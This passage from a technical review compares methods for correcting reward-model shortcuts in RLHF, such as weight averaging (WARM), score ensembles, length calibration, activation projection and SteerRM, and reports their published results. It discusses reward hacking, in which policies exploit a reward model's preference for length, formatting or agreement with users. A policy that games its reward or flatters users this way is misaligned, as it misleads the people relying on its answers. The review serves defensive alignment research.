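The study by Delzer and Bender compares Group DRO and last-layer retraining with a counterfactual method, CFKD, on the same biased image classifiers. CFKD edits each image just enough to change the classifier's answer. A teacher then checks whether the correct answer has also changed. If it hasn't, the edit probably changed only the shortcut, and CFKD adds the edited image to the training data with its original label. This is similar to adding counterfactual pairs to preference data.

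The experiments used five datasets, four of them in two versions. In most versions, the smallest groups had only 8 training images and 2 validation images. The first two rows of the table average the results over all nine versions, and the other rows give worst-group accuracy on two medical datasets.

| Measure | Uncorrected | Last-layer retraining | Group DRO | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy across groups | 64.7 | 68.8 | 71.3 | 84.1 |
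| Worst-group accuracy | 22.3 | 35.8 | 48.4 | 63.4 |
| Worst group, ovarian follicles | 48.1 | 70.8 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| Worst group, tissue images (asymmetric version) | 42.1 | 60.5 | 75.6 | 36.2 |

Both group methods helped on average, but CFKD helped considerably more. New examples add information about a small group that extra weight on the same eight images can't provide. On the tissue images, however, CFKD lowered worst-group accuracy by about 6 points.

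The comparison also favors CFKD in some ways. Its teacher, a model trained on balanced data that stood in for a human expert, gave it information the other methods lacked. Last-layer retraining normally uses held-out data, but here it reused training images. The classifier already got almost all of them right, so little loss was left to learn from. Group DRO had a similar disadvantage because the researchers applied it to finished classifiers instead of training with it from the start.

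Last-layer retraining did best on the follicle images, where it had 93 images from each group and the classifier still misclassified some of them. Delzer and Bender note that earlier studies got good results from both group methods with several hundred examples in the smallest groups.

Small groups also make it hard to choose between models. With two validation images in a group, one image changes the group's accuracy by 50 points, and a classifier that guesses at random between two classes gets both right a quarter of the time. When Delzer and Bender varied the settings of other methods that rely on group labels, choosing by validation score sometimes led to a model that did much worse on test data than another candidate.

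Incorrect group labels can make this worse. The researchers also tried to find the groups automatically by clustering maps of which parts of each image influenced the classifier. On one dataset, only 20% of the images assigned to one of the small groups belonged there. A developer who uses a language model to label flattery should check a sample from the smallest group by hand, because high overall accuracy can hide many errors in that group.

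For length alone, preference data contain many pairs in which the shortcut misleads. In the datasets of Singhal and colleagues, the shorter response won between 37% and 44% of the time, whereas the smallest groups in most of the image datasets made up 1% of the data. Group-robust training therefore has less to offer for length. Ordinary training already uses many of these pairs, and moving from a 60/40 split to equal weights is a modest change that a developer could make without Group DRO. The method seems more promising for shortcuts that rarely oppose the label, provided the data include at least a few hundred reliably labeled pairs in which they do.

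Even when the groups are large, a reward model trained on them may not stay accurate once a policy is optimized against it. *Ranking & Reweighting Improves Group Distributional Robustness* (2023) points out that Group DRO assumes that every test group appears in training and that the examples within each group stay similar. An optimized policy breaks the second assumption. On WebGPT, for example, PPO more than doubled the length of responses, so a reward model could be accurate in both length groups on the original pairs and still overrate the policy's much longer answers.

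## Averaging the weights of several reward models

Weight averaging merges several reward models into one. Unlike group-robust training, it doesn't require a developer to know the shortcut or to be able to sort preference pairs by it. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) introduced this method for reward models in *WARM* ("weight averaged reward models").

### From several training runs to one model

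WARM has three steps:

1. Every reward model starts from the same pretrained language model, with the same output layer on top.
2. Each one trains on all the preference pairs, but sees them in a different order and with slightly different settings, such as the learning rate.
3. The developer averages the M resulting sets of weights φ, number by number:

$$\phi_{\text{WARM}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \phi_i$$

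The result is a single reward model of the original size, so scoring a response costs no more than before.

Fine-tuning moves the reward models' weights only a little from their shared starting point, which largely prevents averaging from mixing unrelated units. Such mixing can happen because two neural networks can compute the same function with their internal units in a different order. Researchers call the resulting property of the fine-tuned models linear mode connectivity. With this property, if one model is 75% accurate and another 76%, a model halfway between their weights should be at least 75.5% accurate. Ramé and colleagues confirmed this for reward models. Networks trained from scratch don't have the property, even if they start from the same random weights.

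The runs also have to differ, since averaging identical models changes nothing. The researchers varied the data order, learning rate and dropout (the share of units that training randomly switches off), and started some runs from earlier checkpoints of the supervised fine-tuning that precedes reward modeling. Averaging several checkpoints from one reward-model run worked less well because the early checkpoints were less accurate and the late ones were too similar to one another.

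### How averaging weights differs from averaging scores

The older alternative is an ensemble, which keeps all M models and averages their scores. Running it takes M times as much compute as running one model. *UMM-RM* (2025), which presents a later merging method, describes ensembles that need less compute because their members share one model body and differ only in their output heads or in small trainable add-ons called LoRA adapters. It cites a comparison in which the ensembles with separate adapters were more resistant to reward hacking than those with separate heads.

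If the models' weights are close together, averaging the weights gives almost the same scores as averaging the outputs. Ramé and colleagues explain the remaining difference with a simplified two-layer model. In this model, each run learns to detect a given feature with probability p, and its final layer uses the feature only if the run learned to detect it. Averaging scores over many runs gives the feature a weight proportional to p. Averaging weights scales both the detector and the final layer by p, so the feature's weight is proportional to p². The table shows the result for three features of equal strength.

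| Feature | Share of runs that learn it | Weight with averaged scores | Weight with averaged weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quirk of a few runs | 10% | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| A subtle sign of quality | 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Length | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Weight averaging nearly eliminates the quirk. But it makes length count four times as much as the subtle sign of quality, compared with twice as much when the developer averages scores. If a shortcut is easier to learn than quality, weight averaging could therefore make a reward model rely more on the shortcut relative to quality.

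Ramé and colleagues describe weight averaging as keeping the mechanisms that are invariant across runs, and compare it to invariant risk minimization. The comparison is a bit misleading for shortcuts, because invariant risk minimization compares different environments, whereas WARM's runs all use the same preference pairs. A length skew in those pairs is the same in every run, so it counts as invariant.

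To compare the two kinds of averaging, the researchers swapped 25% of the training labels at random. The weight average fitted the swapped labels less closely than the score average did. It was slightly worse on the correctly labeled training pairs and better on summaries from new policies, though by less than a percentage point in the example they plot. Random swaps are a favorable test for averaging because each run memorizes them in its own way, whereas every run can learn the same simple rule from labelers who consistently favor longer answers.

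### WARM's results on summarization

The main experiments used TL;DR, a collection of Reddit posts to summarize, with preference labels from the large language model PaLM-L. Ramé and colleagues trained ten small reward models and ranked them by accuracy on 92,000 pairs of summaries written by other policies. They then averaged the weights of the best two, the best six or all ten. They tracked true reward using PaLM-L's preferences and a larger "control" reward model, which ranked 80.1% of the 92,000 pairs correctly.

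The best-of-N experiments used up to 8 summaries per post from one policy and up to 1,000 from another. The summaries selected by WARM got higher control scores than those selected by the best single reward model or a two-model score ensemble, with or without label noise. In comparisons judged by PaLM-L, WARM's selections beat randomly selected summaries up to 92.5% of the time. No other reward model's selections won more than half of their comparisons with those of the six-model WARM.

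Reinforcement learning gave clearer evidence of overoptimization. The control score rose at first and later collapsed with every reward model, but averaging more models delayed the collapse. Averaging ten models instead of six delayed the collapse further but didn't raise the peak, perhaps because the last four models were less accurate. The policy trained for 3,500 steps on six averaged models won 79.4% of comparisons with a policy trained for 3,000 steps on the best single reward model.

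The 79.4% figure compares six models with one, so it can't show whether averaging weights is better than averaging scores. The researchers tested score ensembles only with two models, to save computing power. With two models each, WARM achieved higher control scores than the score ensemble, whose policy began to deteriorate early.

None of these experiments measured a specific shortcut. The results don't include summary length, and PaLM-L both labeled the training data and judged the final comparisons. If PaLM-L favored longer summaries, a policy that wrote them would have won more comparisons. The true reward may well have risen, but the experiments can't show whether any shortcut was removed or moved. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that if every reward model relies mainly on length, WARM will probably do the same, and they suggest invariance training or last-layer retraining as possible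 remedies.

### What averaging can cancel

A linear case makes the limit precise. Suppose a reward model's score is a weighted sum of features. Averaging weights and averaging scores then give exactly the same result. Suppose also that run i puts this much weight on length:

$$a_i = 0.3 + \varepsilon_i$$

The 0.3 comes from the preference data, and ε_i is noise from the run's own settings, with mean zero and standard deviation 0.2. Averaging M independent runs leaves the expected weight at 0.3 but reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 0.2/√M, which is about 0.08 for six runs.

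In practice, the runs aren't independent, because they share a starting point and a dataset. Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022) derived a general formula in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, an earlier paper on image classifiers. The expected squared error of the averaged model is approximately:

$$\text{bias}^2 + \frac{1}{M}\,\text{variance} + \frac{M-1}{M}\,\text{covariance}$$

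Bias is the error that remains in the average over all possible runs, variance measures how much individual runs differ from that average, and covariance measures how much the errors of two runs vary together. The approximation holds if the models' weights are close to one another. The table applies the formula to the length example, where the correct weight is zero, so the bias is 0.3.

| Number of runs | Expected weight on length | Noise if runs are independent | Noise if runs correlate at 0.5 |
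|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 6 | 0.3 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.14 |

Averaging also makes the length bias more consistent. If the noise is normally distributed, a single run has about a 7% chance of penalizing length by accident, while the average of six independent runs has about a 1 in 8,000 chance.

Averaging also makes a policy's length bias more predictable, but leaves its typical size about the same. With β = 0.1, the KL-penalized solution multiplies the odds of a response that is one standard deviation longer by e³, or about 20. For single runs within one standard deviation of the mean across runs, this factor ranges from 3 to 148. For averages of six runs, it ranges from about 9 to 45.

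In best-of-N sampling, averaging can make responses longer. Suppose that, across responses to a prompt, quality contributes a standard deviation of 0.5 to the score, length contributes 0.3, and errors specific to the run contribute 0.4, all independently. The best of 16 samples is then on average 1.25 standard deviations above the mean in quality and 0.75 above it in length. Averaging six runs reduces the error contribution to 0.16, which raises these figures to 1.46 and 0.87. Selection now depends more on what the runs have in common, so the answers get both better and longer, but a win rate alone would show only the improvement.

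The same 2022 paper reached this conclusion for image classifiers. According to its analysis, averaging helps when the test images look different from the training images, because the error then comes mainly from variance. Averaging doesn't help when the relationship between a feature and the label changes, because the error then comes mainly from bias. The researchers confirmed this failure on ColoredMNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits in which the correlation between color and label is reversed between training and test.

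An optimized policy causes both problems. Its responses are unlike the reward models' training data, so the models disagree more about them and averaging helps. It also produces long answers that are no better than short ones, so length no longer correlates with quality as it did in that data.

### Which differences between runs would help

Averaging cancels a shortcut only if its weight is positive in some runs and negative in others. Changing the random seed, data order or learning rate does not systematically produce opposite signs. Training the runs on different data is more promising. If half the runs train on pairs in which longer answers tend to win and half on pairs in which shorter ones do, weights of +0.3 and −0.3 on length average to zero. But a developer who can create the second set by rebalancing could instead balance the data directly and train one model.

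Averaging might cancel only some of the biases in the five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested. On math problems, some of the models favored longer answers and others favored shorter ones, so a suitably weighted average of their scores might be roughly neutral on length. But all five often favored agreeing with a user's wrong answer, and averaging can't remove a bias they all share. The models also have different architectures, so a developer could average their scores but not their weights.

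Ramé and colleagues also mention an extension of WARM in which each run is trained on labels from a different group of people. If one group in four favors flattery and the others are indifferent to it, averaging the models' scores keeps a quarter of the flattery bonus. Averaging their weights keeps only a sixteenth in the simplified two-layer model, but signs of quality that only one group notices would shrink just as much. In theory, the method of Ng and colleagues would remove the flattery bonus completely, because not every group shares it.

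Before relying on averaging, a developer can estimate each run's length bias by scoring the same counterfactual pairs with each run's model. Averaging will help if the estimates are scattered around zero, but it won't remove the bias if they all have the same sign.

### Ensembles of scores and their shared errors

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested score ensembles in *Helping or Herding?* and measured particular features. They pretrained five versions of T5, a language model, at each of three sizes, using different random seeds. For each task, they then fine-tuned every version five times, which gave 25 reward models at each size. This let them compare ensembles whose members differed in pretraining with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning.

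The 25 models were about equally accurate on ordinary validation data, with standard deviations of at most 1.2 percentage points. But when two models with different pretraining seeds scored the same 16 responses, their top choices differed more than half the time. Disagreement grew as reinforcement learning moved the policy away from its starting point, especially between models with different pretraining seeds.

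Varying the pretraining seed also made ensembles more useful. In best-of-N sampling for Reddit summaries, with reward models of 3 billion parameters, the win rates over the starting policy were:

| Reward model | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single model (average) | 85.3% |
| Five models, different fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% |
| Five models, different pretraining seeds | 90.0% |

A larger T5 reward model trained on the same preferences scored the policies. During reinforcement learning, its scores often fell for policies trained on single reward models, but rarely for those trained on ensembles with different pretraining seeds. Evaluation with PaLM-2, which had not been trained on those preferences, revealed more overoptimization. WARM can't get diversity from different pretraining seeds because weight averaging requires models with shared pretraining.

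Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for features that changed sharply during reinforcement learning, using the ensembles with different pretraining seeds.

| Task | Feature | In the preference data | In the policy trained on the ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant dialogue | Answers formatted as a list | About 8% | About 50% |
| Reddit summaries | Length | Slightly greater in chosen summaries | Doubled |
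| Reddit summaries | Text copied from the post | Slightly more in chosen summaries | Doubled |
| News summaries trained for factual consistency | Length and use of numbers | No preference pairs | Both fell rapidly |

The ensemble didn't prevent any of these changes, because its members all rewarded them. The doubling in length is good evidence that an ensemble can raise win rates without removing a length shortcut. It is particularly relevant to WARM, whose main experiments used the same summarization task, although with different labels and models.

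The lists are harder to explain because they appeared in roughly 8% of both chosen and rejected answers, so checking the preference data for skew would not have revealed a problem. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way far from the training data. Different pretraining seeds can't fully prevent this, since all the models learned from samples of the same web text and then from the same preferences.

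*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) had reached a more positive conclusion. It used synthetic preference labels and judged the policies by a simulated "gold" score. Any shortcut in the gold score therefore counts as quality. The remaining errors come largely from limited data and added label noise, which averaging handles well.

### Penalizing disagreement

Unlike a weight average, a score ensemble can lower the reward when its members disagree. Eisenstein and colleagues tried this by subtracting the standard deviation of the members' scores from their mean, but it made little difference overall.

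*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) gives a geometric reason why disagreement between ensemble members can't reveal a shortcut they all share. It splits the members' errors into a part that is the same for all of them and a part that differs. A policy can exploit the shared part because it raises the ensemble's mean score, but disagreement depends only on the part that differs. If three members overrate a padded answer by 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1 points, the ensemble overrates it by 2 points, but the standard deviation of their scores is only about 0.1.

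*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a related result for optimized policies. If n reward models have independent errors that average to zero, the effect of those errors shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If the models share a bias, the policy converges to the optimal policy for the biased average.

### More recent comparisons

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) compared policies trained with InfoRM, which limits the information a reward model can use, against policies trained with other reward models. GPT-4 judged the responses. The table gives InfoRM's win rate averaged over four test sets, so a lower number means the other reward model did better.

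| Opponent's reward model | Llama2-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Single ordinary model | 61% | 71% |
| WARM | 56% | 59% |
| Ensemble with averaged scores | 51% | 44% |

WARM seems to have improved on a single model, but the score ensemble was harder to beat than WARM on all four test sets for both language models. This is the opposite of what Ramé and colleagues found. The evidence is indirect, because WARM and the ensemble weren't compared head to head, and win rates against a third policy don't always predict which of the two would win. The win rates also don't separate better content from length or formatting.

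Using models from different companies doesn't solve the problem either. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), four language models evaluated each math solution, and the reward was the average log-probability they gave to the answer "Yes". One of the four was the policy, and the others were fixed models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. Averaging made the reward smoother than a single evaluator did. Accuracy on grade-school math improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the average reward kept rising. The evaluators were not reward models trained on preferences, but the test had a clear measure of true reward because each answer was either right or wrong.

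Averaging probably works least well when a shortcut accompanies real quality in the preference data, because learning the shortcut then helps every run predict the preferences. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) tested a case like this in *Alignment Tampering*, where an unwanted trait tracked quality in the preference data. WARM did not stop the trait from growing during training. InfoRM and RRM slowed its growth, but quality also improved less.

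## Correcting a reward model after training

Retraining a reward model takes preference data and computing power, and it can change judgments unrelated to the shortcut. A developer can instead leave the weights alone and correct either the score or the internal activations that produce it. A few hundred prompts are often enough to fit such a correction, and the developer can switch it off if it does harm. A retrained reward model should therefore outperform a corrected one to justify the extra data and computing power. The main limitation of a correction is that it can only remove information from the score, so it won't help a reward model that can't tell good answers from bad ones.

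### Subtracting a fitted length effect

Instead of choosing a fixed penalty per token, Huang and colleagues (2025) estimate the effect of length from the reward model's own scores, in a method that Lamparth and colleagues later re-tested. They fit a smooth curve f of score against length ℓ and subtract it:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \gamma f(\ell(y))$$

With γ = 1, the correction subtracts the whole curve. The curve is fitted with LOESS, or locally weighted regression. To estimate the typical score at 200 tokens, LOESS takes the responses closest to that length (a third of the data in the re-test) and fits a straight line to them, giving the nearest ones the most weight. The line's value at 200 is the estimate. Repeating this at every length lets the curve bend. The method needs only scores and lengths, so it works even if the developer has no access to the reward model's weights.

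Bends in the relationship between length and score can matter a lot. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* presents FiMi-RM, which trains a small neural network to predict the score from length alone. The fitted curve rose almost linearly up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and in some cases fell slightly. If length adds 2 points over the first 100 tokens and nothing after that, a straight-line penalty of 2 points per 100 tokens would take 6 points from a 300-token answer that had gained only 2, leaving it 4 points too low.

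FiMi-RM continues training the reward model instead of subtracting its curve afterwards. It penalizes the correlation between the scores and the curve's predictions, and updates the curve and the reward model in turn. This is a form of invariance training, so the results give some idea of what retraining can achieve. For a reward model based on Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy fell from 80.7% to 73.6% on pairs where people preferred the longer response and rose from 56.9% to 65.7% where they preferred the shorter one. Overall accuracy hardly changed (70.1% before, 69.8% after). With best-of-8 sampling, the length-controlled win rate over the starting model rose from 68.3% to 72.6%, compared with 69.2% for a fixed length penalty and 71.4% for ODIN. The experiments didn't include the LOESS calibration, so they can't show whether the retraining was necessary.

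### Projecting out a direction

The final layer of a reward model computes the score from a long list of numbers, the activation vector h. Fein and colleagues look for a direction in this space that represents the shortcut and remove it. For length, they average h over verbose correct solutions to math problems and over concise correct solutions to the same problems. The difference between the two averages, rescaled to length 1, is the direction p. The correction is then:

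$$h_{\text{null}} = h - \alpha\,(p \cdot h)\,p$$

The product p·h measures how far the vector extends along p, and setting α = 1 removes that part completely. To remove several shortcuts at once, the researchers first make their directions perpendicular to each other.

Suppose h has only two numbers, the first tracking correctness and the second length, and the reward model adds them. A short correct answer has h = (2, 1) and a long wrong answer has h = (1, 3), so the wrong answer wins 4 to 3. If the developer finds the exact length direction, p = (0, 1), and removes it, the vectors become (2, 0) and (1, 0), and the correct answer wins 2 to 1.

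Now suppose the verbose examples were also somewhat better than the concise ones, so that p = (0.6, 0.8). For the correct answer, p·h is 2, and the projection gives:

$$(2,\,1) - 2\,(0.6,\,0.8) = (0.8,\,-0.6)$$

The correct answer now scores 0.2. For the wrong answer, p·h is 3 and the result is (−0.8, 0.6), which scores −0.2. The correct answer still scores higher, but the projection has removed most of the reward for correctness along with the reward for length.

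When the score is a weighted sum w·h, projecting h has the same effect as replacing the weights w with w − α(w·p)p, so a developer can edit the final layer once and then score responses without extra computation. In this example, the weights change from (1, 1) to (0.16, −0.12). One more unit of correctness now adds 0.16 points instead of 1, and the bonus for length has become a small penalty. A real activation vector has many more dimensions, so a slightly wrong direction usually does less damage, but the projection still removes any sign of quality that lies along p.

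In the math test that supplied the direction, the projection worked well on most of the newer reward models. Accuracy with verbose correct solutions rose from 56.2% to 75.5% for AllenAI-Llama-8B and from 71.0% to 81.4% for Skywork-Qwen-8B, while accuracy with concise solutions changed by no more than one percentage point. For DeBERTa, which favored long answers, accuracy with verbose solutions fell from 83.7% to 46.6%, about the same as its accuracy with concise solutions. Removing the length bonus therefore left DeBERTa's accuracy near chance on both.

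### Both corrections under best-of-64

Lamparth and colleagues compared the LOESS calibration and the projection on the same five reward models. Fein and Lamparth co-wrote both papers, so this isn't an independent test of the projection. A small Llama model wrote 64 responses to each prompt. The researchers fitted both corrections on 293 AlpacaEval prompts and tested them on 512 others. For the projection, they used the two longest and two shortest responses to each prompt as the contrasting examples. The win rates below are length-controlled and compare the response the corrected model selects with the one the original model selects, so 50% means no difference.

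| Reward model | Within-prompt correlation, original | After calibration | After projection | Win rate, calibration | Win rate, projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
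| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

The calibration reduced the average pooled correlation from 0.316 to 0.037, as intended. But within prompts, the four newer models all ended with negative correlations, three of them stronger than before. The projection reduced the average magnitude of the within-prompt correlation from 0.10 to 0.04 and raised the win rate for four of the five models.

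Differences between prompts probably explain why the calibration failed. If prompts that call for long answers tend to get high scores, the fitted curve rises with length, and subtracting it penalizes the longer of two responses to the same prompt. Math problems could produce the opposite error, because hard problems need long solutions and may get lower scores. The curve would then fall with length, and subtracting it would reward longer solutions. The results on GSM8K, a grade-school math dataset, are consistent with this explanation. The researchers fitted the corrections on 512 problems and tested them on 807 others.

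| Reward model | Within-prompt correlation, original | After calibration | After projection | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, calibration | Accuracy, projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.297 | 0.015 | −0.005 | 32.8% | 32.3% | 36.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.030 | 0.146 | 0.001 | 71.5% | 67.9% | 71.3% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.022 | 0.112 | −0.007 | 68.3% | 68.3% | 68.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | −0.005 | 0.134 | −0.008 | 71.9% | 71.3% | 71.9% |
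| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | −0.024 | 0.074 | −0.013 | 65.8% | 66.2% | 65.7% |

The calibration gave all four newer models a clear preference for longer solutions and lowered AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy by 3.6 points. The projection raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%, but the gain came entirely from DeBERTa. The other four models averaged 69.4% before and after, as expected, since their scores for solutions to the same problem barely depended on length.

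A within-prompt correlation near zero doesn't guarantee better selection. On AlpacaEval, the projection moved AllenAI-Llama-8B's correlation close to zero, yet the model had the lowest win rate in the table, probably because the longest and shortest responses to a prompt also differ in quality, as in the two-number example. The calibration made Skywork-Qwen-0.6B much more biased against length, but its win rate rose slightly. Length-controlled win rates can still depend on response length, so differences of one or two points are weak evidence.

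The comparison may also be unfair to score-level corrections. The projection was fitted to contrasts within each prompt, while the calibration was fitted to scores pooled across prompts, so the calibration may have failed because of the pooling rather than because it corrects scores instead of activations. A developer could remove the differences between prompts by subtracting each prompt's average score and average length before fitting the curve. The researchers also left γ at 1, although Huang and colleagues had reported the best RewardBench results at about 1.4.

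For AllenAI-Llama-8B and Skywork-Qwen-8B, the calibration lowered the AlpacaEval win rate by more than sampling noise would explain, so it either overcorrected or made selection rely on another shortcut.

### Hedging, and how strong a correction should be

Fein and colleagues also removed a hedging direction, which they found by comparing answers with and without "I'm not entirely sure". Before the projection, hedging a correct answer lowered accuracy by 22.6 points on average. Afterward, the drop was at most 1.8 points for any model.

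However, the projection also weakened the preference for directness when the answer was correct. On multiple-choice math questions that they ranked correctly, the four newer models almost always preferred the direct version of a correct answer to the hedged one before the projection, but only 60% to 74% of the time after it. On questions they ranked incorrectly, the preference for directness fell from nearly 100% to between 45% and 61%. Training a policy on the corrected scores would therefore reward it less for sounding certain when it is wrong, but would also reduce the reward for stating correct answers directly.

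The right strength varies between models. In another test, the researchers added a label of low, medium or high confidence to each answer and checked whether the label a reward model preferred correlated with whether it chose the correct answer. They then removed the directions for the three labels using different values of α.

| Reward model | Original | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
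| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

Full removal more than doubled the correlation for Skywork-Qwen-8B but eliminated most of it for AllenAI-Llama-8B, whose preference for high confidence was apparently more informative. Developers should therefore choose α separately for each reward model, using held-out examples with known answers.

A correction can also change the scale of the scores, which ranking accuracy doesn't measure. For one of the Skywork models, removing the hedging direction reduced the average gap between chosen and rejected responses on RewardBench 2 from 20.2 to 5.2 points, while accuracy changed by only 0.1 points. Dividing every score by four has the same effect on a KL-penalized policy as multiplying the KL coefficient β by four, so the policy would stay much closer to the reference policy. A developer who doesn't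 rescale the scores could mistake this weaker optimization for the removal of a shortcut.

### Why projection fails on agreement

To reduce sycophancy, Fein and colleagues found a direction by comparing answers that agreed with a user's suggestion with answers that disagreed, then removed it. The table averages their results over four datasets, weighted equally. They measured agreement with wrong suggestions on questions the reward model could answer correctly on its own, and agreement with correct suggestions on questions it had got wrong.

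| Reward model | Agreement with wrong suggestions, before → after | Agreement with correct suggestions, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 67% → 64% | 44% → 29% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 46% → 35% | 47% → 26% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 26% → 18% | 44% → 26% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 52% → 50% | 82% → 28% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 29% → 24% | 39% → 27% |

In every model, the projection reduced agreement with correct users more than agreement with mistaken users. For AllenAI-Llama-8B, it removed most of the agreement with correct users but hardly any of the agreement with mistaken users.

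The researchers describe sycophancy as a complex bias that one direction can't capture, and they tested this with linear classifiers. In the newer models, a classifier separated the activations of verbose and concise answers almost perfectly (AUROC above 0.99). After the researchers removed the direction it used, a new classifier reached an AUROC of only 0.51 to 0.77. For sycophancy, a classifier trained to separate agreement with wrong suggestions from agreement with correct ones reached only 0.49 to 0.77 before they removed any direction.

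The sycophancy test, however, separates agreement with users who are right from agreement with users who are wrong, rather than agreement from disagreement. Its result is compatible with a single agreement direction that is much the same in both cases. That direction may be easy to find, but removing it can't help, because whether agreement deserves a reward depends on the facts. The same problem would arise for any partly informative feature, such as length, since people want detail on some prompts.

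### Switching off sparse-autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites an activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Ideally, each feature responds to one recognizable thing, such as the asterisks that mark bold type. *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used published autoencoders for Llama 3.1 to make reward models less sensitive to Markdown formatting, without training anything new.

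SteerRM used GPT-4.1 mini to write 500 pairs of responses with the same words, one with Markdown and one without. It measured how much more strongly each autoencoder feature responded to the Markdown version, and kept the ten features that best combined a large average difference with little variation between pairs. Whenever the reward model scores a response, SteerRM sets these features to zero, converts the result back into an activation vector, and passes it to the next layer. It edits only the first ten layers, because autoencoders trained on the original language model poorly reconstruct the activations in a reward model's later layers.

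The table shows accuracy on RM-Bench, where style favors the correct response on the Easy split and the wrong one on the Hard split.

| Reward model and correction | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of six models, original | 88.1 | 74.2 | 46.2 |
| Average of six models, SteerRM | 83.0 | 73.1 | 53.5 |
| Tulu, original | 91.9 | 73.8 | 33.9 |
| Tulu, SteerRM with its own features | 86.4 | 73.6 | 44.2 |
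| Tulu, SteerRM with Skywork's features | 54.2 | 63.4 | 62.3 |

On average, Hard accuracy rose by 7.3 points and Easy accuracy fell by 5.1. The gap between them shrank from 42 to about 30 points, so most of the style preference remained. Length probably accounts for part of what remained, since RM-Bench's richer styles are also longer and the ten features respond only to Markdown. Normal accuracy fell slightly in all six models, which suggests they became slightly worse at judging content.

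Reusing one reward model's features on another can overcorrect. When Sun and colleagues applied the features found on a Skywork model to Tulu, another reward model built on Llama 3.1, Tulu then preferred the plainer style, and its Normal accuracy fell by 10 points. Both models have the features but evidently depend on them to different degrees.

SteerRM concludes that sparse features are necessary because a simpler method, subtracting the average difference between Markdown and plain activations at each layer, lowered overall accuracy to between 48% and 60%. But this method subtracts the same vector from every response, even one without Markdown. At the final layer, that would lower every score equally and leave the rankings unchanged, but at earlier layers it can disrupt all later processing. Projection removes only as much of a direction as each response contains, and it had little effect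 on general accuracy in the experiments by Fein and colleagues. The failure of constant subtraction is therefore weak evidence that a developer needs an autoencoder. SteerRM's main results also come from fixed pairs, so they don't show how a policy would respond to the corrected scores.

### Why some of the length effect should stay

Suppose a reward model adds 0.3 points for an extra paragraph on every prompt. People might think the paragraph is worth 0.3 points when they ask for an explanation and nothing when they ask for a date. Subtracting 0.3 everywhere corrects the scores for date questions but removes credit that explanations deserve. Subtracting 0.15 leaves the paragraph's score 0.15 too high for dates and 0.15 too low for explanations.

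Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, let the correction depend on the prompt. Their method, ALBM, trains a quality head r_Q and a length head r_L, much as ODIN does. Instead of discarding the length head, it trains a third head g that reads the prompt and decides how much length should count:

$$r(x,y) = r_Q(x,y) + g(x)\,r_L(x,y)$$

Each reward model was trained on WebGPT and used to train a policy with PPO. GPT-4o then compared each policy's answers with those of the policy trained on the ordinary reward model.

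| Reward model | Accuracy | Errors when longer response preferred | Errors when shorter response preferred | Policy's mean length | Wins / losses against ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 19.5% | 64.2% | 261 | – |
| Length-balanced data | 59.1% | 44.3% | 37.2% | 125 | 25% / 45% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | 45.1% | 39.1% | 206 | 28% / 31% |
| ALBM | 63.2% | 30.5% | 46.6% | 228 | 37% / 28% |

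Balancing the data and using ODIN both lowered accuracy, because they removed the influence of length even where it helped predict people's choices. ALBM kept some of that influence and slightly improved accuracy. Bu and colleagues sort pairs into "length-sensitive" and "length-neutral" groups by which response people preferred, not by what the prompt asks for. Some of the additional errors in the length-sensitive group may therefore come from removing a real bias.

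ALBM also didn't improve accuracy over ordinary training on other base models. Its accuracy was 63.3% on Llama-3-8B, compared with 64.5% for ordinary training, and 62.9% on Vicuna-13B, compared with 63.3%. It still beat the other two corrections on both models. The PPO results may partly reflect GPT-4o's bias toward longer answers, since ALBM's policy wrote longer answers than the policies trained with the other two corrections.

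ALBM requires training, but a developer could apply the same idea after training by fitting a separate length curve for each type of prompt and subtracting only part of the curve where people want detail. Choosing how much to subtract would require human judgments of responses that differ in length but are equally correct. Preference labels alone aren't enough because they mix the value of detail with labelers' bias toward length.

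### When a correction after training is enough

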